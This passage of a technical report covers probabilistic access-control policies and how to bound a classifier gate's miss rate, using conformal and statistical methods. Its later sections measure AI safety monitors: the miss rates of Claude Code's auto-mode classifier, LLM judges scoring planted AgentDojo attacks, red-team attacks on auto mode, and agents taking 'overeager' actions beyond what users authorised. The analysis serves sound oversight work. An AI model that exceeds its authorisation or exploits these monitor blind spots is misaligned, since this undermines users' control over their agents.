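A rule has an effect (allow or deny), a principal, an action, a resource and a condition. The condition can mention the probability of an event, where an event is a logical formula about the uncertain quantities, such as "the position lies within these walls". In simplified form, the company's rules are

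- allow if the user is an employee and Pr[ position in building 1 ] ≥ 0.95
- deny if Pr[ position in a private area ] ≥ 0.2

PAPL combines allow and deny rules as Cedar does. Its rules are deterministic, so the decision is fixed once the engine has the probabilities.

A policy without probabilities would have to use a single best guess, such as the average of the model's predictions. If the model gives equal probability to the user being in the left-hand or right-hand office, the average lies in the corridor between them, where the user almost certainly isn't.

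### Turning probabilities into linear arithmetic

Probability usually involves multiplication. If two independent events have probabilities *p* and *q*, both happen with probability *pq*, and solvers find products of unknowns much harder than sums. Zhu and Zhang avoid products by using only the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases add up. Their encoding has three steps:

1. Replace each Pr[ *e* ] in the policies with a new real variable, *p*ₑ.
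2. List the combinations of events that could occur, where each event is either true or false. Ask the solver about each combination and drop the impossible ones. Give each remaining case its own variable *u*, for its probability.
3. Require every *u* to lie between 0 and 1 and all of them to add up to 1. Set each *p*ₑ equal to the sum of the *u*'s for the cases in which *e* is true.

Without the last two steps, the solver could give the event variables any values and would often report violations that no distribution could produce.

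In one of Zhu and Zhang's examples, *x* is an uncertain position on a line with three marks, *l* ≤ *m* ≤ *r*. Event 1 is that *x* lies outside the interval from *l* to *r*, and event 2 is that *x* lies between *m* and *r*. One policy allows a request if the probability of event 1, *p*₁, is at least 0.6. Another allows it if the probability of event 2, *p*₂, is at most 0.5. To show that the second policy allows everything the first does, the solver looks for a request that only the first allows, which would need *p*₁ ≥ 0.6 and *p*₂ > 0.5.

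| Where *x* lies | Event 1 | Event 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside *l* to *r* | True | False | *u*₁ |
| Between *m* and *r* | False | True | *u*₂ |
| Between *l* and *m* | False | False | *u*₃ |
| Nowhere | True | True | Impossible, so no variable |

Therefore *p*₁ = *u*₁, *p*₂ = *u*₂ and *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ = 1, so *p*₁ + *p*₂ is at most 1. The request would need a sum above 1.1. The solver finds the contradiction, which proves the claim.

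The mail gateway could use the same reasoning. Suppose its classifier gives probabilities for three kinds of document: medical, other personal data, and no personal data. Rule B now requires Pr[ medical or other personal data ] < 0.5, and the company wants to prove that no document with Pr[ medical ] ≥ 0.5 reaches an unapproved recipient. In Cedar, with a free variable for each of these two probabilities, the solver would return a counterexample with Pr[ medical ] = 0.9 and Pr[ medical or other personal data ] = 0.1. An engineer could rule this out by manually adding the assumption that the first probability can't exceed the second. PAPL's encoding derives this from the definitions of the events, since the second probability is the first plus Pr[ other personal data ], which can't be negative.

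The proof works because both probabilities come from one joint distribution. Two separately trained classifiers might return 0.9 and 0.1, and the proof would not apply to them. For predicates with no known joint distribution, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the predicates are correlated.

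### What the theorem says and what it costs

Zhu and Zhang's theorem is that the encoded formula, with its constraints, has a solution exactly when some request (*M*, *D*) satisfies the policy. The encoding is therefore sound and complete, like the Cedar analyses that Torlak verified. A corollary extends the result to sets of policies, so the solver can compare two sets as Cedar's analysis does.

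But completeness seems to need an extra condition. The published algorithm tests each combination of events separately, and can use different values of the fixed attributes each time. For example, a policy might require Pr[ *l* < *x* < *r* ] ≥ 0.5 and Pr[ *r* < *x* < *l* ] ≥ 0.3, where the request supplies *l* and *r*. Each event is possible for some values of *l* and *r*, so the algorithm gives each a variable that may be positive. But no single request can have both *l* below *r* and *r* below *l*, so the solver would raise a false alarm by reporting a request that can't exist. A result that no violation exists is still valid. The problem can't arise if the events involve only uncertain quantities and constants, such as the coordinates of a fixed room.

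The encoding also allows every possible joint distribution, including ones the model never produces, so PAPL can't prove a property that holds only because two quantities are independent.

With *n* events there can be 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 events. For location rules whose events concern *N* axis-aligned boxes in space, Zhu and Zhang prove that the number of extra variables grows at most as *N*³. The boxes have at most 2*N* faces perpendicular to each axis, which cut that axis into at most 2*N* + 1 pieces and the whole space into at most (2*N* + 1)³ cells. All points in a cell lie inside the same boxes, so each cell belongs to one combination of events. In tests on a laptop, comparing policies with up to a few thousand boxes usually took no more than a few minutes.

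### The two case studies

Zhu and Zhang call a wrongly allowed request a false positive, because "positive" means access in their paper. In this report, a wrongly allowed request is a miss, and a wrongly denied request, which they call a false negative, is a false block.

The first study used recorded phone positions and WiFi signal strengths. It trained three Bayesian neural networks, one each for latitude, longitude and floor. Such a network has a probability distribution over its internal weights instead of one fixed set, so repeated runs give a spread of predictions. The study used 300 random boxes and two tasks: allow users who are probably in the box (probability above 0.7), and deny users who might be in it (probability above 0.2). For each decision, the system took 2,000 samples from the networks and estimated the probability as the share that fell inside the box. The comparison policy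 checked whether the average prediction was inside.

PAPL made fewer misses than the comparison policy, including over ten fewer for two boxes in the first task. Its overall accuracy was 97.78 per cent in the first task and 96.81 in the second, against 97.87 for the comparison policy in both. Zhu and Zhang conclude that PAPL is more robust without sacrificing usability. That is fair for the first task, but in the second PAPL made half as many errors again as the comparison policy. Since misses fell, the extra errors must be false blocks. A deny threshold of 0.2 is more cautious than a best guess, but a company could also make the best-guess policy more cautious by enlarging the forbidden box. The study doesn't compare PAPL with that option.

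The second study used a model that had learned access decisions from past ones in a public dataset about Amazon employees. The task was to impose a new deny-list, such as "nobody in these job families", and Zhu and Zhang invented three for the test. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had to learn each list from examples, whereas the PAPL policy stated it as an ordinary deny rule and left other requests to a Bayesian network. The policy allowed such a request if over 80 per cent of the network's sampled predictions favoured access.

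| Deny-list | System | Misses on the list | All misses | False blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random forest | 4 of 935 | 208 of 1,254 | 250 of 5,300 | 93.0% |
| 1 | PAPL | 0 of 935 | 121 of 1,254 | 738 of 5,300 | 86.9% |
| 2 | Random forest | 35 of 367 | 272 of 715 | 150 of 5,839 | 93.6% |
| 2 | PAPL | 0 of 367 | 168 of 715 | 853 of 5,839 | 84.4% |
| 3 | Random forest | 9 of 77 | 260 of 435 | 155 of 6,119 | 93.7% |
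| 3 | PAPL | 0 of 77 | 179 of 435 | 833 of 6,119 | 84.6% |

The zeros are guaranteed because the deny rule checks only fixed attributes, not probabilities, so the same rule in Cedar would have produced them too. Outside the lists, PAPL still let through well over a hundred forbidden requests each time. It reduced total misses by 31 to 42 per cent, but false blocks rose to between three and six times their previous number.

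It is also hard to say how much of the reduction came from the policy language, because the study changed the classifier and the threshold at the same time. The Bayesian network was better than the random forest at ranking permitted requests above forbidden ones, and the 80 per cent threshold also made it stricter.

### What a reported probability means

PAPL defines Pr[ *e* ] as the probability of *e* under *D*, and *D* comes from the model. The theorem therefore covers what the model reports. For the mail gateway, the provable property is

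P3″: ( allow ∧ ¬*a* ) → Pr[ personal data under *D* ] < 0.5

This has the same gap as P3′, the version about scores: it holds even when the model is wrong about the document.

How well PAPL's theorems apply to real cases depends on whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its reported probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70 per cent of the cases that a calibrated model rates at 0.7 turn out to be true. PAPL's proofs do not require calibration, so the same theorems hold for an overconfident model. A model calibrated on last year's mail may also not be calibrated on this year's.

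Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high miss rate. Suppose owners try to send 1,000 documents to unapproved recipients, and a calibrated classifier rates 900 of them at 0.02 and 100 at 0.8. Then 18 of the first group and 80 of the second contain personal data. The gateway sends the first group, so only 2 per cent of the documents it sends contain personal data, but it misses 18 of the 98 violating requests, or about 18 per cent. A classifier that rates every document at 0.098 is also calibrated, since 98 of the 1,000 contain personal data, but the gateway would send them all and the miss rate would be 100 per cent. To measure the miss rate, the company needs documents that people have labelled.

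The running system adds a smaller error because it estimates probabilities under *D* by sampling. With 2,000 samples and a probability of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 0.01. A user whose probability under the model is 0.69 has roughly a one in six chance of passing a test for "above 0.7". At 0.65 the chance is negligible. More samples would reduce this error, but Zhu and Zhang's prototype already took up to a few seconds per request on a laptop, which is too slow for real-time use.

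Proofs about how events are related remain valid when the probabilities are estimated by sampling. The prototype estimates all the events in one program, and if it counts them over the same samples, the shares obey the laws of probability exactly. For example, the share of samples labelled "medical" can then never exceed the share labelled "medical or other personal data". If a gateway estimated the two shares in separate runs, the first could exceed the second.

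Zhu and Zhang also assume that the devices supplying the data are trustworthy and that the model runs on a secure server. That may be reasonable for company-owned WiFi equipment. In the mail gateway, the sender writes the text that the classifier reads, so securing the server is not enough.

### Counting the requests a policy allows

Probability can also enter through the requests. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) counts how many different requests a policy allows. Ordinary analysis can show that a new version of a policy is more permissive than the old one, but not by how much.

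The tool Quacky translates a policy into a formula and passes it to a model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions. The counter builds a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the permitted strings, then counts the paths through it. This is far faster than using a solver to find solutions one at a time. In one test, the one-at-a-time method found 3,125 solutions in 20 minutes, while Quacky counted 2.2 trillion within a second.

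Eiers and colleagues use request counts to analyze a mistake AWS made in December 2021, when a policy update accidentally let its automated support systems read the contents of stored files. In a simplified version of the policy, with resource names of up to 100 characters, the faulty update allowed 47 actions and 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ requests. Removing the file-reading action cut the number of requests by about a fifth, to 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵. Removing a harmless-looking action that describes a job instead left the count at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ to the precision reported. A yes-or-no comparison would have shown only that both actions increase permissiveness. The count distinguishes the file-reading action, but it measures how many requests an action adds, not how sensitive they are.

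Quacky was tested on 41 policies from AWS's user forums and on 546 altered copies of 29 of them, made for instance by deleting a condition or replacing a list of actions with a wildcard. Dividing the number of requests a policy allows by the number of possible requests gives the probability that it allows a request chosen uniformly at random. Real requests aren't uniformly distributed. Most of the 10²⁰⁵ requests name files that don't exist, but an engineer who knows which files exist can add them as a constraint.

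Even that correction doesn't help much with a classifier's score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0001. Lowering rule B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the number of permitted scores by 40 per cent, from 5,000 to 3,000. But if the classifier gives nearly every document a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, almost no decisions change. The count of permitted scores depends only on the policy, while the number of documents affected also depends on what mail people send and how the classifier scores it.

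## Measuring a classifier's error rate and bounding it

The company can measure how often the score is wrong by running the classifier on documents that people have labelled. It can then use this error rate as a premise to prove a weaker version of P3.

The solver has already proved P3′, which says that the gateway sends nothing to an unapproved recipient unless the score is below 0.5. Personal data can therefore reach an unapproved recipient only if the classifier misses it, so

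Pr[ allow | ¬*a* ∧ *d* ] ≤ Pr[ *s* < 0.5 | ¬*a* ∧ *d* ].

The left-hand side is the gateway's miss rate for P3, and the right-hand side is the classifier's miss rate on the same requests. If a test shows that the classifier misses at most 2 per cent of them, the gateway misses at most 2 per cent too.

In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' approach, an engineer runs a redaction tool or personal-data detector on labelled examples, turns the number of failures into an upper bound on the failure rate, and uses that bound in the policy calculation. The researchers assume that attackers can't influence when the tool fails, which is a strong assumption if the sender writes the document.

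### From test results to an upper bound

Suppose the classifier misses 4 of 400 documents that contain personal data. The estimated miss rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be higher if the sample happened to be easy. The chance of four or fewer misses would be about 10 per cent if the true rate were 2 per cent, and below 1 per cent if it were 3 per cent.

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen level, usually 5 per cent. For *k* misses in *N* documents, it is the value *u* that solves

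Σ C(*N*, *j*) *u*ʲ (1 − *u*)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over *j* = 0, …, *k*.

The solution is also the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *N* − *k*, which a spreadsheet can calculate. For 4 misses in 400, the bound is about 2.3 per cent. If many companies ran such tests, at least 95 per cent of them would get a bound at or above their classifier's true miss rate.

With no misses, the equation reduces to (1 − *u*)ᴺ = 0.05, and *u* is roughly 3/*N* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The company needs about 300 documents without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1 per cent.

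| Misses | Documents with personal data | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 400 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1% | 1.3% |

The calculation treats the documents as independent draws from the mail the guarantee covers, so running a stochastic classifier ten times on each of 40 documents doesn't count as 400 independent trials. Neither does testing it on 400 copies of one form letter.

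Finding the test documents takes more work than the calculation. If about a tenth of outgoing documents contain personal data, people have to read some 4,000 to find 400. They can't read only the documents the classifier flagged, because that sample would contain no misses. Labellers can also overlook personal data, such as a sentence about a colleague who leaves early for dialysis. That document then never enters the test, and if the classifier would have missed it too, the measured miss rate is too low.

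### Choosing a threshold by conformal risk control

The bound above applies to a threshold that the company fixed before the test. It doesn't apply if the company tries twenty thresholds and reports the best-looking one, because that result may be the luckiest. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold from the data while keeping a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) from conformal prediction, an older technique for attaching error guarantees to any model's output.

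Ray applies it to gates like this one. For the mail gateway it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* documents that the gateway ought to stop and that nobody used to train the classifier, and score them. These are the calibration documents.
2. Choose a target miss rate, say 5 per cent.
3. For each possible threshold, count the calibration documents that score below it. Add one, for the document that hasn't arrived yet, and divide by *n* + 1.
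4. Use the highest threshold for which the result is at most 5 per cent. If there isn't one, block everything.

With 400 calibration documents, at most 19 misses are acceptable, because (19 + 1)/401 is just under 5 per cent and (20 + 1)/401 is over it. The threshold is therefore the 20th-lowest score.

This works because of where the next violating document can fall when it is ranked by score together with the 400. If it is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places (ignoring ties). The gateway misses it only if it scores below the 20th-lowest calibration score and so is among the lowest 20 of the 401, which has a probability of 20/401. This doesn't depend on how good the classifier is or how its scores are distributed. A bad classifier gets the same guarantee, but its threshold is so low that the gateway blocks a lot of harmless mail.

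The method also works for errors that aren't all-or-nothing, such as the share of names that a redaction tool leaves in a document. The loss, the number that measures the error, must have an upper limit and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Misses satisfy this, because lowering the threshold never lets an extra document through. But the company might prefer to limit the share of sent documents that contain personal data, and lowering the threshold can raise that share if it stops mostly harmless documents. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly for losses that sometimes rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses and to settings with several parameters.

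### What exchangeability requires

The ranking argument assumes that the new document is "no different in kind" from the calibration documents. Formally, the documents must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Ray points out that this has to hold among the violating cases specifically. The company can start sending twice as much harmless mail without affecting the guarantee, but its documents with personal data must still resemble those in the calibration set.

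That condition can fail in ordinary ways. A new payroll system might export files in a format the classifier has never seen. The company might have calibrated on invented customer lists, while most real leaks are informal sentences in the body of an email. The gateway can also change the messages it receives, if employees learn to reword a message after a block. An attacker who chooses the document breaks the condition outright.

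Randomly splitting one collection of documents into calibration and test halves makes the halves exchangeable by construction. A good result on the test half is therefore a check that the method works, but not evidence of how it will perform on next month's mail.

If the calibration documents are independent draws from one distribution and the mail later changes, the bound rises by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. Suppose a new format later accounts for 10 per cent of violating mail while the rest stays as it was. At worst the gateway misses every document in the new format, so the bound rises from 5 to at most 15 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary changes, but it adds up one such distance for every calibration document. With 400 documents,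 a distance of a tenth of a percentage point for each would add 40 points, so the simpler bound is far more useful where it applies.

They also show how to correct for a change that the company can describe. For example, if the company knows that medical documents have become twice as common among violating mail, it can give the medical calibration documents more weight when it chooses the threshold.

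### A guarantee on average

The 5 per cent from conformal risk control is a marginal guarantee. It is an average over both new documents and the calibration samples the company might have drawn, although the company draws only one sample.

The true miss rate at any one calibrated threshold may be above or below the target. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration samples if no scores are tied. With 400 calibration documents and the threshold at the 20th-lowest score, the miss rate averages just under 5 per cent, but it exceeds 5 per cent in about 47 per cent of samples and 6.9 per cent in about one sample in twenty.

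Many people would read "a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, guaranteed" as a promise about the threshold in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show how to keep that promise with high probability. They also simulated the common practice of setting the threshold so that the observed rate of the more serious error is just within 5 per cent. Across 1,000 datasets drawn from two overlapping bell curves, only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate within 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

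Their remedy is to allow fewer misses in the calibration set. They choose the limit so that the true miss rate exceeds the target for at most a small share of calibration samples, such as 5 per cent. For 400 documents and a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the limit falls from 19 misses to 12, the largest number for which the Clopper-Pearson upper bound stays below the target. The bound remains valid even though the data determine the threshold, because the company fixes the limit before it sees the scores.

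| | Conformal risk control | High-probability rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is at most 5% | Miss rate averaged over calibration samples | Miss rate of the threshold in use, with 95% confidence |
| Misses tolerated in 400 | 19 | 12 |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | About 47% | About 4% |
| Smallest usable calibration set | 19 | 59 |

The stricter rule gives a lower threshold, which causes more false blocks. It also needs at least 59 violating documents, because with only 58, even a threshold that missed none would leave more than a 5 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above the target. The idea is older than conformal risk control. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vladimir Vovk, who helped invent conformal prediction, with a high-probability guarantee of this type in 2012.

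Neither rule guarantees anything about a particular kind of document. Suppose 40 of the 400 calibration documents are medical, and all 19 misses are among them. The gateway meets the overall target but misses nearly half of those 40 medical documents. The company can protect each category by calculating a separate threshold for each and using the lowest, if it has enough documents of each kind.

The average miss rate only loosely limits the miss probability for individual documents. If the gateway misses 5 per cent of violating documents on average, at most 10 per cent of them can have a miss probability of 50 per cent or more, because a larger share would push the average above 5 per cent. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits, including versions that hold with high probability over the calibration sample.

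### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best possible trade-off between misses and false blocks. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose the scores of documents that an owner sends to unapproved recipients are distributed as follows:

| Score | Share of documents with personal data | Share of harmless documents | Harmless mail delivered per point of misses |
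|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 2% | 60% | 30 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8% | 25% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% | 12% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 and above | 60% | 3% | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 15 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduces the miss rate to 2 per cent but raises the false-block rate to 40 per cent.

Now suppose that the company can tolerate a miss rate of 5 per cent and wants to deliver as much harmless mail as possible. The last column shows how much harmless mail each band delivers per percentage point of misses, and the best plan starts with the band where this figure is highest. Letting through everything below 0.2 uses 2 of the 5 points. Letting through three-eighths of the next band, chosen at random, uses the other 3 and brings the delivered share of harmless mail to about 69 per cent and the false-block rate to about 31 per cent.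 Using those 3 points on the band from 0.5 to 0.8 instead would add only 1.2 per cent of harmless mail, rather than 9.4 per cent.

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is among harmless documents divided by how common it is among violating ones. By the lemma, no rule does better than one that uses up the budget in order of this ratio. If the ratio falls steadily as the score rises, that rule is a threshold on the score, with some randomization at the boundary.

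So no wrapper can improve on the best rule if it uses the same information. A wrapper is any code placed around the classifier, for example to rescale its scores or add a second cut-off. A wrapper that sees just the score can only choose what share of each band to let through, and the plan above already does that in the best way. Ray states the result for any information available before the decision, as long as the gate's decisions don't affect what arrives.

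A wrapper that has only one classifier's score can do better with a second classifier's score, or with a second run if the classifier is stochastic, because either adds information. In a small comparison by Ray, averaging three models' scores separated violations from permitted requests slightly better than the best single model did, but the difference was too small to establish an improvement. The text itself also has a frontier, which limits every combination of classifiers that read only that text. Nobody knows where that frontier lies for personal data, and an existing classifier may be well short of it.

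Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews the programming agent's actions, has two stages that balance false blocks against misses differently. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only on actions that the first flagged, and it reads the same input but reasons before it answers. In Anthropic's first published results, the second stage cut the false-block rate on real traffic from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the miss rate on a set of real dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The second stage can release flagged actions but can't flag new ones, so it can't lower the miss rate.

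### Twenty-three judges and too few violations

Ray tested how these methods perform with real models. Twenty-three judges, including open and commercial language models and a dedicated safety classifier, scored the same 132 items from AgentDojo. The items were 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals of planted attacks, which counted as violations. Most judges rated the likelihood that each item broke a policy from 0 to 100.

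One measure of a judge's quality is the probability that it scores a random violation above a random permitted item, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ray found no judge demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model at 0.813. The study used 132 items, so it could have missed sizeable differences. Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 270 to 2,000 items, depending on the judge.

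Ray then used the conformal method to calibrate each judge's threshold on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 500 random splits. With a 5 per cent target, the calibrated threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges.

Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, because there were too few calibration violations. At least 19 are needed, as the table above shows, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. The method adds one miss for the case that hasn't arrived, so even with no misses in the calibration half, the result is 1/18 or 1/19, which is more than 5 per cent. With a threshold that blocks everything, the mail gateway would send only to approved recipients. P3 would then hold, but the company wouldn't need a classifier.

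With a target miss rate of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations and blocked 78 per cent of permitted items. The threshold was the lowest score of any calibration violation, so a single harmless-looking violation was enough to lower it. With a 20 per cent target, the model missed 13.8 per cent of violations, but the upper bound on that estimate was 26.4 per cent. Ray tried four targets for each judge, making 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them. In 26, the upper bound on the miss rate was within the target. In the other 42, the estimate was within the target but the upper bound was not.

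With a better judge, the same guarantee blocks far fewer permitted actions. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, Ray calibrated three sizes of one model family to a 10 per cent target. The half-billion-parameter model had to block everything. The 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58 per cent of permitted actions, and the 7-billion-parameter model blocked 3 per cent. All three stayed within the target on average.

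The AgentDojo results also depend on what counts as a violation. The labels record whether an item came from a user task or an attack, not whether people had judged it dangerous. The judges saw only a line of instruction without its context, and some attack goals look harmless in that form. Ray found that a panel of models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels, so some recorded misses may be disagreements over the definition of a violation.

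A classifier's miss rate can differ greatly from one set of violations to another. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier made by Meta, missed 15 per cent of the violations among the 60 tool calls and 46 per cent of those from AgentDojo, though its false-block rate was nearly the same on both. It was trained on harmful content, and an instruction to send money to the wrong account may contain none.

### Four miss rates for auto mode

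Auto mode has several published miss rates, from 5.7 to 81 per cent. Each describes a different collection of dangerous actions.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number of cases | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real "overeager" actions by the agent | 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
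| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253, including harmless ones | 81% | 74% to 87% |

The first two figures come from the post on how Anthropic built auto mode. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The 17 per cent is 9 misses in 52, with an exact two-sided interval of about 8 to 30 per cent. A proof would use the one-sided upper bound, which is about 28 per cent. The interval for the synthetic attempts is narrower because there were more of them, but none came from real work.

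The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the 52 cases were not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

The third figure comes from the study Anthropic published in August, when it made auto mode the default. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these, while auto mode blocked 937 and missed 116. The interval of 9 to 13 per cent assumes 1,053 independent cases. If many testers saw the same few commands, the uncertainty is larger.

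*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the 81 per cent from an independent test. The researchers wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not, and judged 253 resulting actions one by one. They compare their result with Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate, which they describe as measured "on production traffic", but Anthropic measured that rate on the 52 selected cases. Its 0.4 per cent false-block rate came from 10,000 real tool calls.

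Sampling error could explain the difference between 17 and 11 per cent, since 11 lies well inside the interval for the 52 cases, but it can't explain the 81 per cent in Ji and colleagues' test. Part of that gap arises because 36.8 per cent of the actions in their test belonged to a category that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, so the 81 per cent is a miss rate for the whole permission system. On the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

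Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Ji and colleagues built their tasks around uncertainty about consent, whereas the commands in the August study were clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues describe their result as reflecting a different workload rather than contradicting Anthropic's.

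The miss rate that a user experiences depends on the mix of blatant and ambiguous violations. A system that misses 11 per cent of blatant violations and 81 per cent of ambiguous ones misses 18 per cent overall if a tenth of the violations are ambiguous, and 46 per cent if half are. For the mail gateway, the relevant mix is that of the personal data that the organisation's employees try to send to unapproved recipients, and a supplier's benchmark is unlikely to match it.

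A measured error rate also applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. The August post describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. After an update like this, the mail company would have to rescore its calibration documents and choose a new threshold, even if the new model is better, because the old threshold was chosen from the old model's scores.

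## Combining errors through the logic of a policy

The company can now put an upper bound on how often one classifier misses. But a policy may use several classifier answers. An email can have three attachments, each with its own score, or the company may buy a second classifier and require both to clear a document. The gateway's error rate then depends on how the policy combines the answers and whether the errors tend to happen together.

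### Bounds for "and", "or" and "not"

Suppose that, of the documents the gateway should stop, one classifier misses 2 per cent and another misses 5 per cent. If rule B requires both scores to be below 0.5, the gateway misses a document only when both classifiers miss it. If rule B requires only one score to be below 0.5, the gateway misses a document when at least one classifier does.

The two miss rates alone don't settle how often either of these happens, because the classifiers might miss the same documents or entirely different ones. Still, some limits hold for any events A and B with probabilities *p* and *q*:

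- max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ Pr[ A and B ] ≤ min(*p*, *q*)
- max(*p*, *q*) ≤ Pr[ A or B ] ≤ min(1, *p* + *q*)

These are the Fréchet bounds, and they follow from the identity Pr[ A or B ] = *p* + *q* − Pr[ A and B ]. Pr[ A and B ] can't be larger than the smaller of *p* and *q*, and it can't be negative or so small that Pr[ A or B ] would exceed 1. Some joint distribution reaches each limit, so tightening the bounds requires information about how A and B depend on each other.

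Even knowing its direction helps. Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs*, list the limits for positively correlated events (each makes the other more likely), negatively correlated events and independent ones. For the two classifiers they give:

| Dependence between misses | Both miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0% to 2% | 5% to 7% |
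| Positive | 0.1% to 2% | 5% to 6.9% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Negative | 0% to 0.1% | 6.9% to 7% |

Assuming independence makes little difference to the last column, but it can understate by a factor of twenty the chance that both classifiers miss. A company that buys a second classifier as a backup is relying on that chance being small. The backup can also increase false blocks, because a harmless document now has to pass both classifiers. If their false-block rates are 10 and 15 per cent, the combined rate is between 15 and 25 per cent.

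"Not" turns a probability *p* into 1 − *p*. If the company knows only that a file is sensitive with probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the file is harmless with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The upper bound of 0.8 comes from the lower bound of 0.2, so a policy that uses "not" needs both a lower and an upper bound.

The upper limit on "or" extends to the union bound, which is that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. This gives a crude limit for any policy, because the decision can be wrong only if at least one learned answer is wrong, however the rules combine the answers. If a policy uses four answers and each is wrong on at most 1 per cent of requests, the decision is wrong on at most 4 per cent.

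The union bound applies to the confidence levels too. If the company tests three classifiers and calculates a 95 per cent upper bound for each, the probability that all three bounds hold is at least 85 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in a result that uses all three, it should calculate each bound at about 98.3 per cent.

### Classifiers that fail together

The evidence suggests that different language models' errors have a strong positive correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Two models with no publicly stated relationship chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those questions. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, so using two accurate classifiers doesn't ensure that their errors are unrelated.

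A yes-or-no predicate has only one wrong answer, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for the gateway is how often both are wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some indication for fifteen models, which were all wrong at once on 1.6 per cent of the questions. If each had been wrong on half of the questions, independently of the others, all fifteen would have been wrong together on about one question in 33,000. A majority vote of the fifteen was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

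For a fixed pair of classifiers, the company can avoid the problem by running both on the same labelled documents and counting how often both miss. This gives the pair a single miss rate with its own upper bound. When the combination changes from one request to the next, as when an AI agent handles a different set of files each time, the company has to derive the combined bound from the individual ones instead.

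### Carrying a failure probability through a proof

The gateway around the policy is a program that unpacks attachments, extracts their text, runs the classifier on each one and calls Cedar. A program logic is a set of rules for proving statements such as "if Φ holds before program *c* runs, Ψ holds afterwards". Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, add a number to such statements:

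⊢*β* *c* : Φ ⇒ Ψ

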